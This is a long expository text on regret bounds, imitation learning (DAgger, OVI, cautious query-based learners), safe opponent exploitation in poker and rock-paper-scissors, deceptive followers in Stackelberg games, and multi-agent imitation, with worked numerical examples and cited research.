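To bound the regret, we follow the total weight $W_t$, which starts at $N$. Let $\bar\ell_t$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$, with all losses between 0 and 1. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives

$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\le-\eta\bar\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2}{8},$$

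so the total weight falls quickly if the learner does badly. But it can never fall below the weight of the best candidate, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that candidate's total loss is $L^*$. Adding up the inequality over all rounds and combining the two facts gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell_t-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and then equals $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$.

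For 10 candidates and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is 0.043 and the bound is about 107 mistakes, or 0.011 a round. With a million candidates, it rises only to 263. The proof assumes nothing about how the demonstrator makes her decisions, so the bound holds even if she adapts to the learner. The bound is on expected mistakes, so bad luck in the random draws can push the actual number higher. With 10 candidates, the learner has at least a 95 per cent chance of making no more than 230 mistakes above the best candidate's total.

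The bound of 107 can't be improved much. If the demonstrator tosses a fair coin every day, any learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average, while the best of ten candidates that guess independently makes only about 4,923. No method can therefore guarantee a regret below 77. A smaller regret is possible when one candidate makes few mistakes. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) showed that the lowest achievable regret grows like the square root of the best candidate's number of mistakes.

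With log loss, regret need not grow with the number of rounds. If $\eta=1$ and the learner predicts with the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, each candidate's weight is the probability it gave to everything she has done so far. The learner then gives her whole sequence the average of the probabilities the candidates gave it, which is at least $1/N$ of the highest one. The learner's log loss therefore exceeds the best candidate's by at most $\ln N$, or 2.3 for ten candidates.

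Infinite families of candidates are harder. In *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020) proved that for candidates whose probabilities vary smoothly with $p$ measurements of the situation, the lowest guaranteed regret grows like $T^{p/(p+1)}$. With three measurements, reducing the regret per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

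### What low regret does not promise

If the best candidate is wrong 6,000 times in 10,000 rounds, the learner can make about as many mistakes (the bound allows 6,107), while tossing a coin would lead to only about 5,000. The designer can add a fair coin to the list as an eleventh candidate, which limits the expected number of mistakes to 5,110. This is still a poor result if the demonstrator was following a pattern that no candidate captures. For example, if she alternates between left and right, a learner whose only candidates are "always left" and "always right" can have almost no regret and still be wrong half the time.

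Regret is also measured against the decisions the demonstrator actually made. Always predicting "left" may have been correct on 60 per cent of days, but if the learner had done that, the demonstrator might have turned right every day. A learner with low regret might therefore still have done better by predicting differently, and a far-sighted opponent can exploit this by steering the learner.

Someone who acts on the predictions may instead need them to be *calibrated*, meaning that the demonstrator turns left on about 70 per cent of the days with a forecast of 70 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, credit Foster and Vohra with showing in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve this even against an adversary who adapts. But calibrated forecasts can be uninformative, since forecasting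 her overall average every day is also calibrated. Calibration also becomes exponentially harder as the number of quantities in a forecast grows.

Noarov and colleagues instead ask for forecasts that are right on average over chosen groups of rounds, such as the days when a forecast would make a particular driver brake. Their program's average error over a group of $n$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and it still runs in a manageable time when it forecasts many quantities. A driver who treats these forecasts as correct has low regret, both overall and on the days when she brakes.

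### If she was not reacting after all

The adversarial bound also implies a statistical bound. Suppose the record consists of $T$ situations, each paired with her decision, and that these pairs are independent draws from one distribution. The learner goes through them in order as if it were playing against her, and saves a copy of its policy at the start of each round. At the end it picks one of the $T$ copies at random.

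The copy from round 500 depends only on the first 499 pairs, so pair 500 is a fair test of it. The same is true of every other copy. The average loss during the run is therefore, in expectation, the loss that the randomly chosen copy will have on a new pair. Dividing the regret bound by $T$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss on a new pair}]\;\le\;\min_i\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of candidate }i]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

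With ten candidates and 10,000 pairs, the expected excess loss is at most 0.011. This argument, *online-to-batch conversion*, works for sequences of dependent decisions if each round is a whole run.

The usual statistical method picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the record. A standard argument gives the same bound on its expected excess loss, so preparing for an adversary doesn't weaken the guarantee. The usual method has no such guarantee if the demonstrator reacts to the predictions, because following the candidate with the fewest mistakes so far is a deterministic rule.

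Randomising has a drawback when the data are easy. Merhav and Feder note that when a learner predicts a binary choice, its regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ against arbitrary sequences. In the corresponding statistical problem, where the learner doesn't need to randomise, the rate can be as fast as $1/T$.

### Machines that guess what people will choose

People find it hard to be unpredictable. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) describes experiments by a researcher named Goodfellow, who asked people to make up the results of five coin tosses. For the first toss, 78 per cent chose heads.

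In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Laboratories each built a machine to exploit such habits in matching pennies. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents his machine as a step towards computers that adapt to a changing environment. He thought such computers could be useful to telephone companies.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, a counter went up when repeating would have won and down when changing would have won. The counter stopped at 3 and −3, so the opponent's old habits soon stopped affecting it. If the machine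 had won its last two plays in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of them, it followed the counter with probability 3/4, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and tracked the same eight situations from the human player's side. If the player had done the same thing (repeat or change) on the last two visits to a situation, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

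Shannon and Hagelbarger connected their machines through an umpire machine and let them play several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the match in software, and Shannon's machine won by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays. A newer program, which looks for the longest recent pattern that has occurred before, beat Shannon's machine by 57.3 to 42.7 and Hagelbarger's by 54.6 to 45.4. It usually beat people too, but Breazu and colleagues gave no scores for those games because the scores depended so much on the player. Another recent program, which combines Bayesian learning with a model of how people reason about each other, beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

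These successes came against people who didn't know the rule. A player who knew Shannon's rule and kept track of all eight situations could win three plays in four. Whenever the machine predicts a repetition, she does the opposite and wins. The next time that situation comes up, the machine chooses at random, so she wins half the time and can set up another prediction of a repetition.

Exponential weights would protect the machine from such a player. A natural list of candidates is the $2^8=256$ fixed tables that predict "repeat" or "change" for each of the eight situations. But in a game of 100 plays, the regret bound for 256 candidates is 17. If the best table is right 60 times, the learner is guaranteed only 43 correct predictions, fewer than the 50 expected from flipping a coin. If the table keeps that success rate, the guarantee exceeds the coin's expected score after about 280 plays.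 Hagelbarger's machine had no guarantee, but its short memory suited opponents who changed their habits during a game, whereas regret compares the learner with one table for the whole game.

### DAgger and the learner's own mistakes

The same theory applies to a cooperative demonstrator when the learner's situations keep changing. In DAgger (2011), the demonstrator answers questions about the situations that the learner's current policy $\pi_k$ reaches. After each round, the learner fits its next policy to all her answers so far.

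Each new policy takes the car into different situations, so the data are not independent draws from one distribution. Ross and his co-authors treated the changing situations as moves by an adversary. Let $\ell_k(\pi)$ be the average loss of policy $\pi$ in the situations that $\pi_k$ reaches. A regret bound that holds for every sequence of losses also holds for one that the learner's own driving brings about, so after $K$ rounds

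$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k(\pi_k)\;\le\;\min_\pi\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k(\pi)+\frac{R_K}{K}.$$

The left-hand side is the learner's average loss in the situations it reaches by itself, which behavioural cloning doesn't measure. At least one of the $K$ policies has a loss no higher than this average. This is why errors don't compound in DAgger if the demonstrator can correct any mistake quickly.

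Fitting a policy to all past data is deterministic, so at the fork this method could fail every time. The proof avoids this by using losses that are strongly convex in the policy's parameters, such as squared error with a penalty on large weights. One more batch of answers then changes the fitted policy only slightly, so the method keeps regret small without randomising.

Like other low-regret methods, DAgger guarantees little when every candidate policy is poor. If the learner reaches situations where no available policy imitates the demonstrator well, the minimum on the right is large.

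### What queries add

Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning removed much of the original argument for queries, at least when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. Viano and colleagues found a benefit from queries for learners that can represent only her action values.

The OVI method learns the policy for one step of the run at a time. To learn step 5, it follows the finished policies for steps 1 to 4 and asks the demonstrator for an action in each situation it reaches. It then plays a game in which the adversary picks the action values $Q$ that most favour the demonstrator's actions over the learner's. The learner responds by multiplying the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$ and rescaling, which is exponential weights with actions as the candidates. The policy for step 5 doesn't affect which situations come up at that step, so they stay fixed during the game,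 whereas in DAgger they change with every new policy.

Viano and colleagues worked out when a learner can succeed with a number of demonstrations or queries that depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, apart from factors such as the horizon and the accuracy:

| The learner can represent | From a record alone | With queries |
|---|---|---|
| Her policy | Yes, by cloning | Yes, by DAgger |
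| Her action values | No | Yes, by OVI |
| Only the reward | No | No |

In the problems behind the second row, runs have only two decisions and the learner has only two candidate value functions. A learner with only a record of demonstrations may still need a number of them proportional to the number of states. It may choose an action that is as good as the demonstrator's but leads to a situation she never visits, where the record doesn't help. OVI solves these problems with one query in such a situation. Knowing the reward is not enough, even with queries, because the learner can then identify the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

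Under OVI's guarantee, halving the shortfall in reward can take 16 times as many queries. A variant needs only four times as many queries, but still 16 times as much practice. In Viano and colleagues' four control tasks, cloning and DAgger also performed well when the learner's network was as large as the demonstrator's. OVI is also less suitable for prediction. In an artificial problem with many equally good policies, OVI approached the demonstrator's reward much faster than DAgger, but its runs remained as different from hers as they were at the start.

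### Asking when the candidates disagree

DAgger and OVI both train in repeated runs that each start afresh. A driver with only one car can't learn that way, because a crash may end the learning for good. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that can't restart. At each step, the learner either acts or hands the decision to the demonstrator.

The learner has a finite or countable list of candidate policies, each with a prior probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using only the steps where the demonstrator acted. It then ranks the candidates by probability and keeps those whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of themselves and all higher-ranked ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it, and asks the demonstrator with whatever probability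 is left over.

For example, if two candidates remain and they assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to turning left, the learner turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.2, and asks with probability 0.2. If one candidate assigned probability 1 to turning left and the other assigned probability 1 to turning right, the learner would always ask.

This caution limits how far the learner can depart from her behaviour. As long as her true policy is among the remaining candidates, the probability that the learner itself chooses an action is never higher than the probability that she would. If we include the times when the learner asks her, the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times hers, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking, so an action she would never take still has probability zero.

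Cohen and colleagues assume that her true policy is on the list, with prior probability $w$. They prove that it always remains among the candidates the learner considers with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. They also bound how often the learner asks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The sum is finite over an endless run, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero.

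With two actions, ten equally likely candidates and $\alpha=0.001$, the demonstrator's policy stays in consideration with probability at least 0.99, but the bound is about $5\times10^{11}$. Another theorem shows that events she would almost never cause remain unlikely when the learner acts. With the same numbers, even for a single step, its bound falls below 1 only for events she would cause with probability below $10^{-3000}$. These theorems show that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but they don't give a useful estimate of the risk in practice.

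The method did far better in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner had 531,441 candidate policies and set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the candidates started with equal probability, the theorem's bound for this example would be about $2\times10^{50}$.

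Exponential weights work even if the demonstrator's true policy is not on the list of candidates, but they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best candidate. Cohen and colleagues' method guarantees that the learner will behave like the demonstrator herself, provided that her policy, which can react to anything that has happened, is on the list. They acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person.

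The theorem about unlikely events also requires that neither the demonstrator nor the environment responds to who chose an action. A demonstrator who decides differently because she knows the learner asked her would break this condition, even if she only meant to help.

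## When acting on a prediction lets an opponent exploit the learner

A demonstrator and a learner play rock-paper-scissors. The demonstrator has played rock 100 times in a row, and the learner, which has recorded every round, now plays paper each time. The demonstrator then switches to scissors and keeps winning until the learner adapts. Although the learner's record was accurate, acting on it made the learner easy to beat.

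Setting this up may cost her nothing. Suppose the learner plays at random for the first 100 rounds while it builds the record, then plays the best response to that record for the next 100. Every move earns zero on average against random play, so on average she loses nothing by playing rock in the first 100 rounds, and she wins 100 pence in the next 100. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, call this the *get-taught-and-exploited problem*, a name from Sandholm's earlier work.

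The *exploitability* of a strategy $\sigma$ is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the game value $v$:

$$\mathrm{ex}(\sigma)=v-\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau),$$

where $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is the learner's expected payoff when the opponent plays $\tau$. In rock-paper-scissors $v$ is zero. Random play has an exploitability of zero, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. Random play is safe but earns nothing, even from someone who never plays anything but rock.

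### Trusting the model only part of the time

In 2007, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise. The learner has a model of the opponent, $\tau_0$, and assumes that she follows it with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever hurts the learner most. The strategy that does best under this assumption is a *restricted Nash response*:

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\Bigl[p\,u(\sigma,\tau_0)+(1-p)\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)\Bigr].$$

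If the model is constant rock, the answer depends on $p$ as follows:

| Probability of following the model | Learner's strategy | Payoff against constant rock | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle strategy adds some rock because rock beats scissors, the move she would use against paper. A cruder compromise is to play paper in a third of the rounds and at random in the rest. It also risks losing 1/3 a round, but earns only 1/3 against constant rock, half as much as the middle strategy.

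Johanson and his co-authors proved that no strategy earns more against the model $\tau_0$ than the learner's without being more exploitable. The second term of the formula depends only on a strategy's exploitability, so a strategy that was no more exploitable and earned more against $\tau_0$ would have a higher total, and the learner would have chosen it instead.

In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), McCracken and Bowling had already suggested that the learner should set a limit on its exploitability and find the best response within that limit. This gives the same kind of strategy as a restricted Nash response but is much harder to compute in large games. To compute a restricted Nash response, the program adds a hidden chance event at the start of the game that decides whether the opponent has to follow the model, and can then use any method that solves ordinary zero-sum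 games.

With constant rock as the model, the assumption defines a constraint set of opponents who play rock with probability at least $p$. If the opponent played rock in 80 of 100 independent rounds, Hoeffding's inequality puts that probability at 0.664 or more with 95 per cent confidence. The learner's best strategy is then paper 2/3 and rock 1/3, which earns at least 0.33 a round against everyone in the set. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, by Wang, Boularias and colleagues, also uses a set that contains the opponent's true strategy with high probability, so the learner's expected payoff exceeds the game value with high probability. But an opponent who has been playing rock as bait leaves the set when she switches to scissors. The 0.33 bound then no longer holds, and the learner is guaranteed only the worst-case payoff of −1/3 a round.

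### The poker experiments

Johanson and his co-authors tested the method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $9\times10^{17}$ states. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

They usually modelled each opponent, which was another poker program, from five million hands it had played against a simple program that called or raised at random. They grouped similar hands together to shrink the game, then counted how often the opponent chose each action in each situation. They assumed that the opponent would call in any situation that never came up. A best response is calculated as if that assumption were true, so it may be set up to exploit a weakness the opponent doesn't have.

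The table gives the winnings of three kinds of player against seven programs. For the restricted responses, the researchers chose $p$ to keep exploitability at about 100.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium | Best response to this opponent | Restricted response to this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
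| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 |

The best responses did poorly against opponents they were not designed for. A60 is a terrible player, but every best response designed for a different opponent lost to it. Averaged over these seven programs and the near-equilibrium player, the best responses' results ranged from a loss of 148 to a gain of 3, while the restricted responses gained between 43 and 78. The near-equilibrium player gained 56, more than three of the seven restricted responses did, so a learner may do better with no model than with a model of the wrong opponent.

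A player can prepare several responses and choose between them during the match. Johanson and his co-authors gave a low-regret algorithm four responses to choose from and had it play 1,000-hand matches. Two of its opponents were competition programs that it had no model of. When choosing among restricted responses, the algorithm won more from these two than the near-equilibrium player did, but it did poorly when choosing among best responses.

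Few opponents will play five million hands first. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program instead starts from an approximate equilibrium and adjusts its model of the opponent as it plays. Suppose the equilibrium strategy raises half the time, and the opponent has raised in 3 hands out of 10. If the program gives the equilibrium the weight of five imaginary hands, it estimates the opponent's raising frequency as $(2.5+3)/15$, or 37 per cent.

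How often she raises doesn't show which cards she raises with. Ganzfried and Sandholm wanted to assume that she plays the least exploitable strategy that fits the observed frequencies, which is again a worst case over a constraint set. Computing that strategy could take weeks, so their program uses one close to the equilibrium instead. One version assumes that she raises with roughly her best 37 per cent of hands. The program won significantly more than an approximate equilibrium strategy against several opponents, including competition entries. But it plays an unrestricted best response to its model, so an opponent can still teach it to expect one way of playing and then exploit it by switching to another.

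### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A learner that gambles with its past winnings can lose on average, because those winnings may be luck. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors for a penny a round, choosing at random in the first round and playing paper in the second if it won the first. It wins the first round a third of the time, and an opponent who then plays scissors takes the penny back. If it doesn't win, it plays at random again. Over the two rounds, it loses a third of a penny on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded from this problem that no learner could exploit an opponent by leaving equilibrium and still guarantee the game value.

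They disproved this themselves in 2015. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain the solution, which is to count the opponent's errors instead of the learner's winnings. An error, or *gift*, is a strategy that does worse than necessary against one of the learner's equilibrium strategies. The learner keeps an account, $k$, that starts at zero and changes after each round by

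$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the mixed strategy the learner used and $a_t$ is the opponent's move. The payoff is an average over the learner's own random choices, so luck in those choices doesn't count. In each round, the learner may use only strategies whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. The account therefore never goes below zero, and the learner's expected total is at least the game value times the number of rounds.

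Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns zero on average against random play. A learner that follows this rule can't be tricked by an opponent who pretends to play rock every time, but it also never profits from one who really does. Gifts become possible with a fourth move, "forfeit", which loses to the other three. If the opponent forfeits once while the learner plays the other three moves at random, the account rises to one penny. The learner can then risk playing paper against a predicted rock. If the opponent plays rock, the account rises to two pence. If the opponent plays scissors, it falls to zero, and the learner goes back to playing at random.

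McCracken and Bowling's earlier algorithm also adds a small allowance every round, so it can exploit opponents in games without gifts. If the allowance in round $t$ is $1/t$ pence, it adds up to about 7.5 pence over 1,000 rounds, which is the most the learner can expect to lose. The loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the total payoff may fall below the game value in a match of fixed length.

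In poker, the learner often can't see everything the opponent would have done, so it computes each gift by assuming that she played as well as possible apart from the actions it saw. In the versions Jeary and Turrini study, the learner must also see her cards at the end of every hand, which real poker often doesn't allow.

Jeary and Turrini adapted three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms to start from an approximate equilibrium. They tested the adapted versions on a six-card version of Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which each player gets one card. In each match, the learner played 1,000 hands in the weaker seat, where the game value is −0.061 per hand. The researchers repeated each match 40,000 times.

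| Learner | Random opponent | Slightly imperfect opponent | Opponent who plays at random for 100 hands, then best responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exploits | 0.141 | −0.038 | −0.041 |
| Best response within the account | 0.270 | −0.036 | −0.035 |
| Full best response once the account covers it | 0.202 | −0.037 | −0.040 |
| Saves the account for the end | 0.172 | −0.037 | −0.042 |

The last column shows an extreme form of the get-taught-and-exploited problem, since the opponent plays 100 hands at random and then best responds to the learner for 900. Even so, the two algorithms that risk their accumulated gains early did better than a learner that never exploits, because the opponent lost so much in her random hands. Against a slightly imperfect opponent, safe exploitation gained very little.

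An exact equilibrium is impractical to compute for large games, so Jeary and Turrini let the learner start from any strategy and replace $v$ with that strategy's worst-case payoff. A learner that started from a solution of the three-card game had a worst-case payoff of −0.098 in the six-card game. It earned 0.481 per hand against the random opponent, more than the learner with the better starting strategy. With a lower worst-case payoff, more of an opponent's play counts as a gift, so the learner can take larger risks, but it is also guaranteed less.

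More recently, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) combines these two lines of work. Its program uses observed frequencies to propose responses to an opponent who must partly follow the model. Before using a response, the program computes its exact worst-case loss in the original game, which is possible only when the game is small enough to solve. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* addresses both deceptive opponents and inaccurate models.

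Ganzfried (2025) shows in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that existing methods of modeling opponents can also fail to learn the strategy of an opponent who never changes it. People may not always notice that a program is exploiting them. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adults played 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different pattern in their moves. People noticed when the pattern was simple and could even exploit the program in return, but they found more complicated patterns much harder to escape.

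### Opponents who hide what they want

A learner may also infer an opponent's preferences from her choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning. This is common in *Stackelberg games*, where a leader announces a mixed strategy and a follower responds to it. If the leader is learning what the follower wants, the follower can act as though she wanted something else.

Suppose a guard patrols one of two warehouses, North or South, each night and chooses North with probability $x$. A burglar learns $x$ and then picks a warehouse. He gets nothing if the guard is there. A burglary costs the owner 3 in North and 1 in South, but the burglar values the goods in North at 1 and the goods in South at 3.

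If the guard knows this, he sets $x=1/4$. She is then indifferent between the warehouses, and robs South if he patrols North very slightly more often. The owner loses 0.25 a night on average, and she gains 0.75. Now suppose the guard has to learn her preferences, and she acts as if she valued North at 3 and South at 1, robbing North whenever $x$ is below 3/4. The guard settles on $x=3/4$, and she robs South and gains 2.25 on average. The owner loses 0.75, which is what the guard could have guaranteed without learning anything about her.

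Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) found in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that a deceptive attacker normally leads the defender to the strategy that is best against a worst-case opponent, so the defender's learning is wasted. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can always compute preferences to imitate that are optimal or nearly optimal for her, even when she has infinitely many to choose from.

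As a defence, Gan and colleagues propose that the leader decide in advance how to respond to each kind of behaviour, taking into account that it may be an imitation. In the example, the guard could set $x=0.74$ for anyone who acts as if she valued North at 3 and South at 1. To keep up the pretence, the burglar would then have to rob North, which gives her only 0.26, so she does better by being honest. The guard loses slightly more to a burglar who really has those preferences, an average of 0.78 instead of 0.75.

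This works if the burglar can imitate only that one type. She could instead pretend to value North at 2.8, so the guard needs a rule that accounts for every preference she might imitate. Gan and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for a finite list of possible preferences, and a heuristic for an infinite or unknown one. The example also assumes that she keeps pretending. If she robbed South after the guard had settled on 0.74, she would gain 2.22.

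### Steering a low-regret learner

A low-regret learner is fairly safe in a zero-sum game. Over 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs between −1 and 1 pence, exponential weights would lose at most about 21 pence in total on average, however cleverly the opponent played. That figure is the regret bound, which limits how far the learner's average total can fall below that of the best single move in hindsight. The best move's total is never negative, because the totals of the three moves always add up to zero.

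In other games, an opponent can gain by steering the learner instead of defeating it. *The Gift Exchange Game* (Damer, Gini and Rosenschein, 2019) uses a computer search to find strategies for influencing what a learning opponent does. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) works out how much an opponent can gain by steering. In the game below, the demonstrator chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses A, B or C. Each cell gives the demonstrator's payoff and then the learner's.

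| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If she commits to any fixed mixture of Up and Down and the learner best responds, she can't average more than zero. She wants the learner to choose C while she plays Down, but the learner prefers B if she plays Down more than half the time.

Instead she can play Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and chooses the action with the highest total, as exponential weights nearly does. After the first half, the totals are 100 for A, −1,000 for B and zero for C. In the second half, A's total falls below zero after 100 rounds, while B's rises by one each round but doesn't reach zero until the end. The learner therefore chooses C for 900 rounds, and she earns 2 per round during that time, an average of 0.9 over the whole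 game.

The learner has no regret, because its total is zero and no single action would have done better. But if it had chosen B every time it chose C, it would have earned 900 more. *Swap regret* measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing each action with another in this way. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that against a learner with low swap regret, the demonstrator can't do appreciably better than by committing to a fixed mixture of actions. Ordinary low regret gives the same protection when the learner has only two actions.

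The standard method for getting low swap regret needs roughly $N$ times as many rounds as exponential weights to reach the same accuracy, where $N$ is the number of actions. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) strengthen the case for low swap regret in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*. They proved that another algorithm does at least as well as exponential weights against every far-sighted opponent in the long run, and much better against some. They also proved that no algorithm improves in this way on one with low swap regret.

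### Predicting several players together

Sometimes nobody is trying to mislead the learner, but the people it observes are responding to each other. Suppose two drivers arrive at a junction. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, each gets −3. A traffic light tells one to go and the other to wait. Neither can gain by ignoring the light if the other obeys it, so this is a *correlated equilibrium*. The term covers any way of choosing joint actions where no player who knows only their own action would gain by changing it while the others keep to theirs.

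A learner that knows the payoffs but has no record of the drivers' behavior could assume only that they are in some correlated equilibrium. When one driver goes, the other must then be at least three times as likely to wait as to go. Under log loss, the safest prediction is the joint distribution with the highest entropy that meets the equilibrium conditions, for the same reason as with a single demonstrator. This distribution gives each driver a probability of about 0.31 of going alone, with 0.27 for both waiting and 0.10 for both going. Without the equilibrium assumption, each of the four outcomes would get 0.25.

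Usually the learner has a record of past play but doesn't know the payoffs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) study this *inverse equilibrium problem* in *Computational Rationalization*. They assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, with unknown weights. Whatever the weights are, the players must have no more to gain by deviating from the predicted play than from the observed play. The learner chooses the most uncertain prediction that meets this condition. The players don't have to be perfectly rational, because the condition compares the predicted play only with their past play.

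These comparisons can be much easier to estimate than the full pattern of play. Five drivers with four routes each have 1,024 possible joint choices, but only 60 ways for one driver to replace one route with another. Each replacement needs an estimate for every feature. Because the method learns about payoffs as well as frequencies, it can also make predictions for a new game with the same features. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's maximum causal entropy correlated equilibria extend the idea of the junction example to sequences of decisions.

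### When a perfect copy is still exploitable

Suppose a company trains a navigation app by imitating an earlier app that coordinated drivers well. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, compare two ways to judge the new app. The *value gap* is how much worse off a driver would be than with the old app if everyone followed the recommendations. The *regret gap* also allows for drivers who ignore them. In this setting, regret means the most that any driver $i$ could gain by deviating:

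$$R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\bigl[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ is the app's policy, $\phi_i$ is a way of deviating from it, and $J_i$ is the driver's expected total reward. The regret gap is the new app's regret minus the old app's. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell had introduced the same comparison for games with a single decision.

A value gap of zero doesn't guarantee a small regret gap. Suppose the old app kept everyone on the motorway. If a driver had left, the app would have redirected the others so that the driver gained nothing. Nobody ever left, so the record doesn't show how the app would have redirected them, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The new app can copy every recorded recommendation perfectly and still redirect the others in a way that makes leaving worthwhile. Tang and his colleagues constructed a game in which every state and action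 occurs as often under the new app as under the old one, yet the regret gap grows in proportion to the horizon $T$.

Practice doesn't solve the problem either. A single learner can use it to avoid compounding errors, but here the learner doesn't know what the old app would have recommended. The learner has to get that from a record that covers every situation or by asking. The table gives the resulting bounds on the regret gap, ignoring constant factors.

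| Method | What it needs | Regret gap at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | A record that covers every state | $\varepsilon uT/\beta$ |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The same, and practice | $\varepsilon uT/\beta$ |
| MALICE | The same, and practice | $\varepsilon uT$ |
| BLADES | Practice, and a demonstrator who answers questions | $\varepsilon uT$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error by each method's own measure, $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong joint action can cause if the old app then takes over, and $\beta$ is the smallest share of time that the old app spends in any state. With $T=100$, $\varepsilon=0.001$, $u=2$ and $\beta=0.001$, the bound for cloning is 200. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, so the regret can never exceed 200 anyway. The bound for MALICE and BLADES is 0.2.

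MALICE reweights the recorded situations according to how often they would occur under each possible deviation, and minimises the error for the worst one. BLADES simulates the deviations and asks the demonstrator what to recommend in the resulting situations. For both methods, $\varepsilon$ is the error under the worst deviation, which is harder to make small than cloning's average error, so the comparison slightly favours them. Both also go through every deviation in turn, and with only ten states and two actions, each driver has about a million. Tang and his colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

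The same problem affects a learner that copies a strong player in a zero-sum game. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, assume that the recorded play comes from two players in equilibrium, so neither could exploit the other. They ask when copies of these players will be equally hard to exploit.

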